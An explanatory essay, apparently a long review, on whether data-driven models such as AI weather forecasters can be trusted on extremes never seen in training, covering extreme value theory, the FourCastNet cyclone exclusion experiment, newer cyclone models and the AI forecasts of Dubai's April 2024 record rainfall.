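# Can data-driven models be trusted on extremes never seen in training?

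## Extremes, tails and what it means for an event to be unseen

A data-driven model is fitted to past records instead of being built from laws written in advance. Such models now forecast the weather, price insurance against hurricanes and floods, and support claims that an AI system is safe to use. The events that matter most to their users often lie in the tail, the part of a probability distribution that holds its rarest and largest values. Models have few records of such events to learn from, and sometimes none.

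On 30 June 2021 the temperature in Kelowna, a city in British Columbia, reached 44.6 °C. *Extreme Values*, Smith and Weissman's textbook on the statistics of rare events, plots the city's highest temperature for each year from 1984 to 2022, and the 2021 value is more than 5 °C above the next highest. A model fitted in 2020 to Kelowna's temperatures would have had no comparable day in its training data.

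### Return periods and short records

The usual measure of rarity is the return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. Gumbel (1941) gave the idea an early mathematical treatment in *The Return Period of Flood Flows*. A 200-year flood has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year. Such floods occur at irregular intervals, so the chance of at least one in any 200 years is 63%, and two can occur in successive years.

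Relying on the average can also mean missing a danger altogether. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* (Ricci and Sheng, 2017) describes a tsunami study for New Zealand that left out giant landslides on the flanks of Hawaiian volcanoes. Modellers had linked such landslides to waves of hundreds of metres, but the landslides' return periods were well beyond the 2,500 years the study covered. Yet an event with a return period of 10,000 years has a 22% chance of happening within 2,500 years.

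AI weather models train on roughly 43 years of data. The chance that a given place has no 200-year event in that time is 0.995^43, or about 81%, so the record has only about a 19% chance of containing one. When it does contain one, a simple count overstates the event's frequency, putting it at once every 43 years.

A record-breaking event exceeds the largest value in a stated historical period. If the climate does not change and the years are independent, each of n years is equally likely to hold the largest value, so the latest year sets a record with probability 1/n. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025) point out in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* that this holds whatever the distribution. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on gives, on average, about five records in the first century and fewer than ten in 10,000 years.

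In an unchanging climate, the chance that any one place sets a new record for a given calendar month in year 44 is 2.3%. Across 10,000 places, that is about 230 new records, so researchers can collect many local records and test models on them. Warming has changed these odds. Fischer and colleagues find that all-time daily heat records on land were broken in 2016–2024 at about 4.1 times the rate expected in an unchanging climate, and cold records at less than half the expected rate.

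### Three ways to be unseen

Lin and Emanuel (2015), in *Grey swan tropical cyclones*, use the term gray swan for a high-impact storm that history alone would not predict but that may be foreseeable from physical knowledge combined with historical data. They call a storm that surprises everybody a black swan. They do not count Hurricane Sandy as a gray swan, although in 2012 it set the record for storm tide at the southern tip of Manhattan. Sandy's surge, the part of the water level due to the storm itself, was 2.8 m there, lower than the 4.0 m produced by a hurricane in 1821.

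Lin and Emanuel's most striking case is the Persian Gulf, which has no recorded tropical cyclone. They simulated 3,100 storms that could raise a surge at Dubai in the climate of 1980–2010. The second-worst had winds of 65 metres per second and raised the water by 5.7 m. It is a regional gray swan because only the place is new. Other seas have had many cyclones that strong, so a model trained on the whole globe might carry over what it learned elsewhere (translocation). The worst storm's winds reached 115 metres per second, compared with 87 for Typhoon Haiyan, the strongest observed anywhere when they wrote. It is a global gray swan because no ocean has a record of a storm that strong. A model therefore has to extrapolate, which means predicting stronger events correctly after learning only from weaker ones of the same kind.

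Calling an event "out of distribution", meaning outside the range or kind of cases in the training data, is not very informative unless we specify the variable and the region. Kelowna's 44.6 °C was new as a temperature only locally, since it would be unremarkable in a hot desert. As a departure from what is normal for the place, it may have had very few equals.

An event can also be unseen because it is caused by a process that is rare or absent in the data. Fischer and colleagues discuss rainfall, which comes from both weather fronts and convection, the rising warm air that builds thunderstorms. If convective rain has the heavier tail, it will eventually account for nearly all record-breaking rainfall, however rarely convection occurs. If convection causes one annual maximum in ten, 43 years of data include about four years that are relevant to the next extreme downpour and 39 that describe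 a different process. In the worst case, such as a climate that has crossed a tipping point, the data contain no examples of the process that causes the extreme, and more data of the same kind would not help much.

### Forecasting an event and estimating its frequency

Predicting next week's storm and estimating how often such storms occur are separate tasks, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. A forecast starts from today's atmosphere. Five days before a heatwave, the high-pressure system responsible may already be in place, so the model has to predict only how that system will evolve. A frequency estimate has no such starting point. It depends on the whole distribution, including combinations of conditions that have never occurred, and nobody can wait long enough to check an estimate such as "once in 200 years".

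Weather services have long made forecasts with physics-based models, which solve equations of motion, energy and moisture. Those equations apply to violent storms as well as mild ones. But the models also use approximate formulas, tuned to observations, for processes too small for their grids, such as cloud formation. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past atmospheric states to predict the next one. It makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the next starting state. Its training data usually come from a reanalysis, which combines observations with the output of a physics-based model to reconstruct past global weather. The standard reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

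Either kind of model can produce a deterministic forecast, which is a single predicted value or state without an estimate of its uncertainty. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts for the same period, typically from slightly different starting conditions, and their spread indicates the uncertainty. If five of 50 forecasts in an ensemble show a record, a forecaster can estimate a 10% chance of one, whereas a deterministic forecast can only show a record or not.

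Estimating how often extremes occur takes very many simulated years. An emulator is useful here because it is a learned model that imitates a slower simulation or a reconstructed record with much less computation. Lin and Emanuel estimated frequencies differently. They scattered weak seedling storms over an ocean basin, let the large-scale winds carry them, and used a physical model to work out how strong each would become given the sea temperature, humidity and wind shear. A second model computed the surge from storms that passed near the chosen city. The return period of a given surge then follows from how often the simulated surges exceed it.

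### Extreme value theory

A simulation like that needs a good physical account of the hazard, whereas extreme value theory needs only the data to extend the observed part of a tail into the unobserved part.

The classical version works with block maxima, such as the highest sea level of each year. Let F(z) be the chance that one observation stays below the level z. If a year has n independent observations, the chance that they all stay below z is F(z) to the power n. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, warns that if F is estimated from all the data and then raised to this power, very small errors in F become substantial errors in the result. For example, F(z) values of 0.9999 and 0.9998 are almost impossible to tell apart with daily data, but over 365 days they give annual chances of 3.6% and 7.0% that z is exceeded.

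The way out is to model the maxima directly. Fisher and Tippett (1928), in *Limiting forms of the frequency distribution of the largest or smallest member*, showed that as n grows, the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, can settle into only a few forms, whatever F may be. Coles sketches the reason. The largest of 1,000 observations is also the largest of ten maxima, each taken over 100 observations. A limiting distribution must therefore keep its form when one takes maxima from it, apart from a change of location and scale, and only one family does so. It is the generalized extreme value distribution:

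$$G(z)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here μ sets the location and σ the scale. The shape parameter ξ determines the type of tail. When ξ is negative (the Weibull type), the tail stops at a finite maximum. When ξ is zero (the Gumbel type), there is no maximum, but the probabilities shrink exponentially. When ξ is positive (the Fréchet type), they shrink only as a power of the size, and enormous values remain possible. Insurance losses often look like the Fréchet type. Smith and Weissman describe 393 claims by an oil company over 15 years. The largest claim made up 26% of the total cost, and the ten largest made up 55%.

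Annual maxima waste information, because the second-worst storm of a bad year may beat the worst of a quiet one. The alternative is to keep every event above a high threshold and to model the excess, the amount by which it goes over. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, put inference about the upper tail on this footing. For a high enough threshold the excesses follow, approximately, the generalized Pareto distribution:

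$$\Pr(\text{excess}\le y)=1-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The ξ in this formula is the same as the one for the maxima.

### How much rests on the shape

If events cross the threshold once a year on average and σ is 1, the excess with a return period of T years is the one that each event has a 1/T chance of exceeding. It equals (T^ξ − 1)/ξ, or the natural logarithm of T when ξ is zero.

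| Return period | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 200 years | 3.3 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 years | 4.2 | 9.2 | 26.5 |

At ten years the three tails are close enough for ordinary scatter to hide the difference, but at 200 years the heaviest gives almost three times the excess of the lightest. With ξ = −0.2, no event can exceed the threshold by more than 5.

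Real records are often not enough to determine which column applies. Coles fits the annual maximum sea levels at Port Pirie in South Australia for 1923–1987 and obtains a ξ of −0.05, with a standard error of about 0.1. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.14, so the fit does not establish whether sea levels there have an upper limit. For rainfall, according to *A critical review of probability of extreme rainfall*, the Gumbel type looks appropriate when only a few decades of measurements exist and does well for return periods of five to ten years, but long records show that it can seriously underestimate the largest falls.

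Even when the type of tail is clear, the size of the largest possible event can remain very uncertain. Smith and Weissman reanalyse 92 years of floods at Hartford, Connecticut, where ξ is firmly negative and the estimated maximum possible flood is 33.2 feet. The standard 95% interval for that maximum is 28.1 to 38.3 feet, which includes values below the 30-foot flood already in the data. Their Bayesian analysis, which allows asymmetric uncertainty, gives 30.8 to 48.6 feet, a range wide enough to change how an engineer would design a flood wall.

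The shape parameter ξ also affects how much the next record will exceed the last. Fischer and colleagues explain that in a stable climate, these margins tend to shrink over time when ξ is negative and grow when it is positive. For daily rainfall, ξ is usually positive, so the next record may exceed the last by a wide margin even after a long wait.

### What the theory assumes

The events have to be similar in kind and at most weakly dependent, so that ten hot days in one heatwave are not counted as ten separate pieces of evidence. Conditions also have to be stable. Coles remarks that a "1000-year return level" is meaningful only if the process does not change, and it is more realistic to speak of a level that has a low probability of being exceeded in a given year under current conditions. Statisticians can let the parameters vary with, say, global temperature, but then they have to estimate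 more parameters from the same few extremes.

There must also be enough data for the limiting form to be a fair approximation. Longer blocks bring the maxima closer to the limit but leave fewer of them to fit. This can be a serious problem for the normal distribution, whose maxima Fisher and Tippett described as approaching their limit "with extreme slowness".

Coles acknowledges that extrapolation with these models rests on "unverifiable assumptions" and advises treating the calculated uncertainties as lower bounds. He argues that someone has to choose the height of the sea wall anyway, and that a method with some rationale is better than one with none. That seems right when only the record is available. When physics can also be used, the two approaches may disagree, as they do for Cairns in Australia. An earlier study, which extended the historical storm record statistically, put the 100-year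 surge at about 1.3 m and the 1,000-year surge at about 2.3 m. Lin and Emanuel's simulations give 1.6 m and 3.5 m. The gap widens from about 0.3 m at 100 years, which is near the range of the data, to about 1.2 m at 1,000 years, which is much further from it. Geological traces of past floods on that coast also support the higher figures.

The simulations have weaknesses too. Lin and Emanuel held the outer radius of their storms at its average value. When they let it vary in a test for Tampa, Florida, the return period of the city's 1921 surge dropped from between 100 and 300 years to as little as 60. They also extrapolated at the far end of the upper tail, by fitting a generalized Pareto curve to the simulated Tampa surges, although they had thousands of physically simulated storms to fit instead of a handful.

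### What "trust" can mean

Often the claim is only that one model does better than another, as in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025). The better model can still be poor, and which model scores better may depend on the scoring rule, because a score computed only over days that turned out extreme favours models that predict extremes too often.

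Calibration is a different requirement. It means that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that a record is set on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of one. A calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. Someone who forecasts a 0.5% chance of a 200-year flood every year, at every place, is perfectly calibrated in a stable climate but never warns anyone that a flood is more likely than usual. Calibration is also hard to check in the tail. One site with 43 years of data will have had 0.2 such floods on average. A thousand sites will have had about 215 in total, but neighbouring rivers flood in the same storms, so these provide weaker evidence than 215 independent floods would.

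The owner of a dam may want an even stronger assurance, that the model is never badly wrong. Testing alone cannot provide it. A thousand independent trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, and only if future cases resemble the trials. Any stronger assurance requires an argument, based on the mechanism, that the river or the machine cannot do much worse than it has so far.

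## A weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones

A forecast can be scored only against a storm that has happened, so researchers can test a model on a past storm after removing it and every storm like it from the training data and training the model from scratch. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early use of this method, in which Scher and Messori (2019) trained a neural network on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution circles chaotically around two loops. The network reproduced the motion almost perfectly when its training data covered all of it, but performed very poorly on any part that the researchers had removed.

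That result need not carry over to weather. Weak and strong cyclones obey the same physics, so a model that has learned from weak ones how pressure, wind and moisture affect each other might also forecast strong ones correctly. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model that predicts 20 atmospheric variables across the globe in six-hour steps. Its developers had already shown in *FourCastNet* (2022) that it could forecast the drop in pressure as Hurricane Michael grew from a tropical depression into a Category 5 hurricane in about three days. But the training data contained many other intense cyclones, and the forecast could not show whether the model needed them.

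### Five versions of the same record

The Saffir–Simpson scale sorts hurricanes by wind speed, from Category 1 to Category 5. Sun and colleagues instead used the air pressure at the storm's centre, which falls as a storm strengthens. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). For every snapshot of the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2015, they took the lowest sea-level pressure anywhere within 30 degrees of the equator. This minimum was below about 989 hPa in a quarter of the snapshots and below 970 hPa in one in 20.

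In this experiment, a strong cyclone was one with a pressure below 988 hPa, roughly Category 3 to 5. A storm counted as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. FourCastNet's training uses the next two snapshots as targets, so the two snapshots before each strong cyclone also had to be removed. Setting the threshold at 988 hPa instead of 989 kept the total data removed at 25%.

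| Training set | What Sun and colleagues removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every snapshot with a strong cyclone anywhere in the tropics (25% of the data) |
| Random | The same number of snapshots, chosen at random from those without a strong cyclone |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Snapshots with a strong cyclone in that basin |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Snapshots with a strong cyclone in that basin |

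The random set is the control. If losing a quarter of the data were enough to spoil the forecasts, the version trained on this set would fail too. Of the two one-basin sets, the Western Pacific accounts for about half of what the global filter removed and the North Atlantic for only about 9%, so the version without strong Atlantic storms lost little of its training data.

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different networks. Sun and colleagues therefore trained five networks on each training set, 25 in all. Each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

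Sun and colleagues tested the networks on the 20 cyclones of 2018–2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5. Their *Supporting Information* (2025) lists 13 in the Western Pacific, four in the North Atlantic and three in the Indian Ocean. One of the Indian Ocean cyclones never existed; the physics-based model behind ERA5 produced it by mistake. Each network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting states, for a total of 255 per storm for each version of the model. One batch of forecasts started a day before the storm's pressure reached 988 hPa and another started a day after.

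### Hurricane Lee and the other storms

In September 2023, the winds of Hurricane Lee in the Atlantic increased by about 140 km/h in 24 hours. The full and random versions forecast this intensification fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts predicted pressures below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening from the start and then slowly recovering, and none went below 980 hPa in five days. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues put the ERA5 value at 960 hPa in an article for SIAM News.

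All the forecasts wrongly showed Lee weakening, so nothing in the output indicated an error. The ensemble varied the starting state and the random numbers used at the start of training. Neither variation could reveal the problem because the same storms were missing from the training data of all five networks.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started early, the version trained without strong cyclones showed some skill for about a day. As the real storm approached 988 hPa, the forecast storm almost stopped strengthening and barely got below 980 hPa. When a forecast started late, from a state already more intense than any tropical state in the training data, the forecast storm weakened towards the range the network had trained on. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

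Otherwise, this version performed about as well as the other two, with similar errors for global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. It also predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare. A weather service comparing the three versions on standard scores would have had no reason to reject this one, even though it missed every Category 5 storm.

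### What strong storms elsewhere contributed

The two versions trained without strong cyclones from just one basin did much better. Each predicted that all the test storms in that basin would intensify, whether the forecast started early or late, and pressure in many of the predicted storms fell well below 970 hPa. The version without strong Western Pacific cyclones matched the fully trained one for three of the 13 Western Pacific storms. It was usually worse for the rest, perhaps because it had fewer intense storms to learn from. The Atlantic result is weaker evidence because it rests on four storms.

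Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. FourCastNet evidently applied something it learned about intense cyclones in one ocean to another, which is an example of translocation.

Strong storms outside the tropics gave the model no such help. The training set without strong cyclones still contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures under 988 hPa, so low pressure itself was not new. But the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released as moisture condenses in rising air, and its strongest winds are close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, and its winds are distributed differently. In the tropics, wind speed increases markedly as pressure drops below 1,000 hPa.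 This relationship is much weaker in the mid-latitudes, where winds are often light even when the pressure is low.

For a network that takes in the whole state of the atmosphere, an event can be out of distribution if it combines familiar values of individual variables in a new way. This makes it hard to decide in advance whether a future storm counts as unseen, because checking each variable against its record value isn't enough.

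### Gradient-wind balance

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms were physically consistent. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, air circling a cyclone is close to gradient-wind balance. The pressure difference pulls the air inwards, while two effects act outwards: the centrifugal force of the circling motion and the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation. In an equation:

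$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from the centre, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that grows with latitude. Z is the height at which the pressure equals a fixed value, such as 500 hPa. Z is lowest at the centre of the storm, and its slope determines the inward pull. For a wind of 40 metres per second at 100 km from the centre, at a latitude of 20 degrees, the two terms on the right are 0.016 and 0.002 metres per second squared. Z must therefore rise by about 1.8 metres per kilometre from the centre.

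The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy the equation at all distances, as expected of data that come largely from a physics-based model. FourCastNet's storms violate it within about 200 km of the centre. The wind speeds implied by the pressure field are about right, but they peak farther from the centre than the winds the network forecast. A damage estimate based on the pressure field would therefore differ from one based on the forecast winds.

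The fully trained version broke the balance about as badly and still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the imbalance alone doesn't explain why the version trained without strong cyclones failed on them. Sun and colleagues conclude that it failed mainly because its training data contained no comparable storms, and that enforcing the balance might not help. The fully trained version's results also show that a network can predict a storm's central pressure without reproducing the balance that holds the storm together, so a good intensity forecast is poor evidence that a network has learned the physics.

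### How far the result reaches

The comparison with the random control is strong evidence that removing the strong storms caused FourCastNet's failure. Extending this conclusion to other models and hazards takes more argument. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was publicly available for training and took much less computing to train than its successors. They expect current models to have the same limitation because these also learn without built-in physics. This is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't establish it. They also say that models might be able to learn some other kinds of extreme from weaker examples.

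ERA5's grid points are about 28 km apart, too far to resolve the core of a cyclone, and its storms are weaker than the real ones. "Category 5" here means the most intense storms in ERA5. The category labels are also inconsistent. The paper describes the forecast for Lee as a moderate Category 3 storm, while a SIAM News article by the same authors puts 980 hPa in the Category 2 range.

The experiment also tested extrapolation far beyond the training data. The strongest tropical storms in training were at 988 hPa, and the test storms were below 970 hPa. The forecasts went somewhat beyond the training range, to around 980 hPa. A real record-breaking cyclone may exceed the previous record by only a little, and the experiment provides little evidence about such small steps.

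The filter may also have made the test harsher by biasing the training data. It removed the 12 hours before a storm crossed 988 hPa, so the remaining storms near that level were those that did not cross it soon afterwards. A network could learn from this that cyclones near 988 hPa stop strengthening. Any natural record has the same bias at its extreme end, since no storm in it goes beyond the strongest, but there the bias affects only a handful of snapshots. The filter created the bias at intensities that storms routinely pass through. The one-basin versions overcame the same bias in one ocean, but they had complete examples from other oceans to learn from.

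### Newer models on real cyclones

FourCastNet is deterministic, and Messori and colleagues explain that deterministic models, which are usually trained to minimise the average squared error, tend to smooth out extremes. If a storm is equally likely to reach 960 or 985 hPa, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 972.5 hPa, which is wrong in either case. Many newer models produce ensembles and are trained on the continuous ranked probability score instead. This score is the average distance between the ensemble's members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members, and lower is better. In the same example, a large ensemble with half its members at 960 hPa and half at 985 hPa scores 12.5 − 6.25 = 6.25 whichever outcome occurs, whereas one with every member at 972.5 hPa scores 12.5. Training on this score therefore rewards a model for keeping the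 intense storm as a possibility.

The strongest results on real cyclones come from WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model presented in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). It was trained on decades of global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, with their measured winds and pressures. The model outputs each storm's maximum wind directly, so the coarse grid no longer limits the intensity forecast.

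Its average five-day track error for the storms of 2023 and 2024 was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Its three-day intensity forecasts were 3.75 knots (about 7 km/h) more accurate than those of the high-resolution hurricane model from NOAA, the US weather agency. Alet and colleagues equate this with ten years of progress in physics-based models.

They also tested forecasts of rapid intensification, an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, as happened with Lee. Forecasts were scored by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. The score rose from just under 0.3 for the leading operational models to 0.5, meaning there were as many correct warnings as false alarms and misses combined. The stated probabilities of rapid intensification were generally well calibrated.

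Other recent models have improved less on intensity than on location. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three probabilistic AI models with the European Centre's ensemble on 178 cyclones of hurricane strength. They tested GenCast and FourCastNet 3, a successor of the model in the exclusion experiment, on 125 storms from 2021–2023. They used 53 storms from 2025 to test FGN, which uses the same kind of network as WeatherNext Cyclones, and a version of GenCast adjusted to operational data. FGN's probabilistic forecasts of location were better than the European ensemble's for about 90% of the 2025 storms that the team could score.

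Yet FGN and GenCast both predicted peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the European ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles also had too little spread, and the actual wind was too often stronger than every member predicted. But Chalumeau and colleagues found that the relation between wind and pressure was realistic. Across storms and forecasts, the rank correlation between strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. Matching this correlation is a looser requirement than gradient-wind balance, which ties wind to pressure at each distance from the centre.

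The weak winds probably have a different cause from FourCastNet's failure on unseen storms. FGN and GenCast produced a range of intensities close to that of ERA5, even after further training on operational data with stronger storms. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the ERA5 training still influenced the models. WeatherNext Cyclones largely overcame the problem by learning from observed storms, which fits this explanation.

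### Why the exclusion test still needs repeating

Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events. They are right about intense cyclones as a class, but they withheld no strong storms from training. For each test year they retrained the model on all data through the previous year, so the model that forecast Lee had trained on every major hurricane in the database through 2022. Training on a database of cyclones helps with events that are scarce in ordinary weather data, but it gives the model no examples of storms more intense than any in the database. The probabilistic score has the same limit, because it rewards a model for including an intense storm only if such storms occur in the training data.

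Repeating the test would mean removing the strong cyclones from both of the model's data sources and training it again. Messori and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed literature up to 30 October 2026 and reviewed 73 comparisons of AI and physics-based forecasts. The only cyclone exclusion test they cite is the one on FourCastNet, and they add that few independent evaluations of the newer generative and ensemble models exist. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, a study of Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) considered a similar test of the AI model GraphCast but did not attempt it because it needed too much computing. At least one neighbouring field has used the method. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator whose developers withheld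 the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey.

The computing needed for retraining is a weaker excuse for large companies. Alet and colleagues report that training WeatherNext Cyclones took 560 processor-days, while the 25 FourCastNet networks took about 700 in total. The processors differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the developers of WeatherNext Cyclones should be able to train a few more versions of it.

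Until someone runs that test, Sun and colleagues hold that "the burden of proof is on anyone who claims" that these models extrapolate. This is the right default for storm warnings, because false reassurance can lead to deaths. The ensemble may not reveal the error, so a check has to come from a different kind of model. Alet and colleagues found that the errors of WeatherNext Cyclones are no more correlated with those of physics-based models than the physics-based models' errors are with each other, and often less. When they combined it with the US National Hurricane Center's existing average of intensity models, the best weighting gave WeatherNext Cyclones a weight of 42%, and the combination beat the existing average by 5 to 14%, depending on the lead time.

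Improving the AI models themselves is harder. Giving rare storms more weight in training does not help with storms that are absent from the training data. Sun and colleagues see more promise in simulating very intense cyclones with physics-based models and adding them to the data. However, it is not yet clear how to insert such a storm into a realistic global snapshot without disrupting the surrounding weather.

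## Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024

On 16 April 2024 a storm brought Dubai Airport 144 mm of rain in 24 hours, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, put the highest total in the country at 259.5 mm, reportedly a national record. The floods killed five people and cost insurers about US$3 billion. No AI weather model had a comparable storm for the region in its training data, even though no one had removed such storms from the data.

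*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from three such models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, AIFS from the European Centre and FuXi from Fudan University. In ERA5, a 100 by 100 km square around Dubai received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its 12-hour maximum between 1979 and 2020 was 33 mm, and that period covers the ERA5 training data of all three models. The team fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the area's heaviest daily rainfall and estimated the storm's return period at 154 years. The 90% interval runs from 38 to about 140,000 years, so four decades of data hardly constrain how rare the storm was.

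Five days ahead, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi all forecast the storm's timing to within 12 hours, and GraphCast and AIFS forecast rainfall peaks of more than 50 mm. Even eight days ahead, GraphCast forecast a peak of over 40 mm. FuXi put the storm in the right place but forecast only about 25 mm, which would not have been a record.

GraphCast and AIFS forecast rainfall that exceeded the local maximum by half, while FuXi's forecast stayed below it. These results are puzzling after FourCastNet's failure on Category 5 cyclones. Sun and colleagues think that GraphCast and AIFS had learned from storms in other regions and that FuXi fell short mostly because its forecasts blur, so in their view neither result shows whether a model can extrapolate.

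### Two routes to an unseen event

In the study, an event is out of distribution when at least one variable exceeds every value in the training data for that place. The definition is local because the models receive latitude, longitude and topography as inputs and could in principle learn a separate rule for each location.

In Dubai's case, extrapolation would mean that a model had learned enough about wind, moisture and rain from ordinary rainstorms there to predict a much larger one correctly. Translocation would mean that the model applied to Dubai what it had learned from storms elsewhere that were at least about as strong and dynamically similar (driven by the same physical processes).

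A global gray swan is more intense than any similar event in the training data, so a model cannot forecast it through translocation, and a correct forecast would be clear evidence of extrapolation. If the Dubai storm was only a regional gray swan, with equally intense storms elsewhere in the training data, a correct forecast could have come from either translocation or extrapolation.

### Similar storms elsewhere

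The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, the ordinary type of mid-latitude storm. To find similar storms, Sun and colleagues tracked low-pressure centres in ERA5 and discarded any within 500 km of a known tropical cyclone. They kept storms from November to April with more than 60 mm of rain in 12 hours somewhere within 1,500 km of the centre. They found many between 20 and 50 degrees north, and the wettest produced 126 mm.

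This comparison may make the argument look slightly stronger than it is. Dubai's 60 mm is an average over 10,000 square kilometres, but the description of the method suggests that the figures for other storms are local maxima. ERA5 shows more than 100 mm in 12 hours at some points near Dubai, so the storm may have been closer to the top of the range than a comparison of 60 mm with 126 mm implies.

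Unlike the rain, neither the southerly wind about 1.5 km above the ground nor the humidity at that height set a record for Dubai, though both were high. But together they carried more moisture northwards than any earlier weather there had. As an invented example, suppose that a region's strongest wind on record, 20 metres per second, came with dry air holding 4 grams of water per kilogram, and that its dampest air, at 14 grams per kilogram, came with a wind of 5 metres per second. Multiplying wind by humidity gives 80 for the first day and 70 for the second. A day with a wind of 16 metres per second and 12 grams of water per kilogram breaks neither record, but its product is 192. The similar storms elsewhere already included combinations of wind and humidity like Dubai's.

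So the models had suitable storms to learn from. To see whether they could draw on distant information at all, Sun and colleagues computed the effective receptive field, which measures how strongly each input, at each place, influences a chosen output. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each internal weight would change the error. The same algorithm can start from one output and continue back to the inputs. Here the output was P, the rainfall forecast for the wettest grid point near Dubai six hours ahead, and the result is the derivative

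$$\frac{\partial P_{\text{Dubai}}}{\partial X}$$

for every input X. A large value for humidity over Iran, say, means that slightly damper air there would change the forecast for Dubai noticeably.

GraphCast's rainfall forecast depended mainly on nearby inputs. It also depended, more weakly, on points all over the globe, arranged in the pattern of the mesh that carries information through the network. The influential inputs for AIFS formed a band of latitudes, and for most variables the influence stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. Even a sound wave travels only about 6,500 km in six hours, so some of this influence cannot be physical.

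The wide receptive field is weak evidence for translocation, because it shows which locations a forecast draws current information from, not which past storms shaped the network's weights. GraphCast uses the same weights in different regions, so a rule learned in Florida could apply in Dubai even if each forecast depended only on local inputs. In their 2025 preprint, Sun and colleagues cited the wide receptive field as support for translocation. In the published version, they say only that the network can use distant information, and they rely on an experiment to show that it learned from distant storms.

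### Capping the rain in other regions

For the experiment, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast, which means they trained the already trained network further, on a modified version of ERA5 for 2008–2017. They capped the rain in all the similar storms outside the Dubai area at 15 mm per six hours, or 30 mm per 12 hours, close to Dubai's old maximum, and left the data for Dubai itself unchanged. The fine-tuning made five passes through the data at a very low learning rate. They reasoned that the cap should make no difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms.

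Altering the data lowered the five-day rainfall forecast for Dubai from over 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm. The forecast of winds and pressure remained good, and global accuracy across 72 test forecasts from 2024 hardly changed. Rainfall forecasts changed substantially across the northern mid-latitudes but very little in the tropics, where the team had not altered the data.

This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about rain in one region affects its forecasts in another. It is weaker evidence about how the original forecast came about. Retraining without the heavy storms would have left a gap in the data, whereas capping the rainfall kept those storms' wind and moisture but paired them with false totals. Even if GraphCast had originally learned the link between moisture and rain entirely from weak storms, fine-tuning would have taught it that rain in heavy storms stops at 30 mm,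 and the Dubai forecast would still have dropped.

Sun and colleagues also report no control version fine-tuned on unaltered rainfall, but this omission probably matters less. Besides the altered rainfall, the main change was that fine-tuning used one-day forecasts instead of three-day ones. Shorter training forecasts tend to reduce smoothing, which should make the predicted rain heavier.

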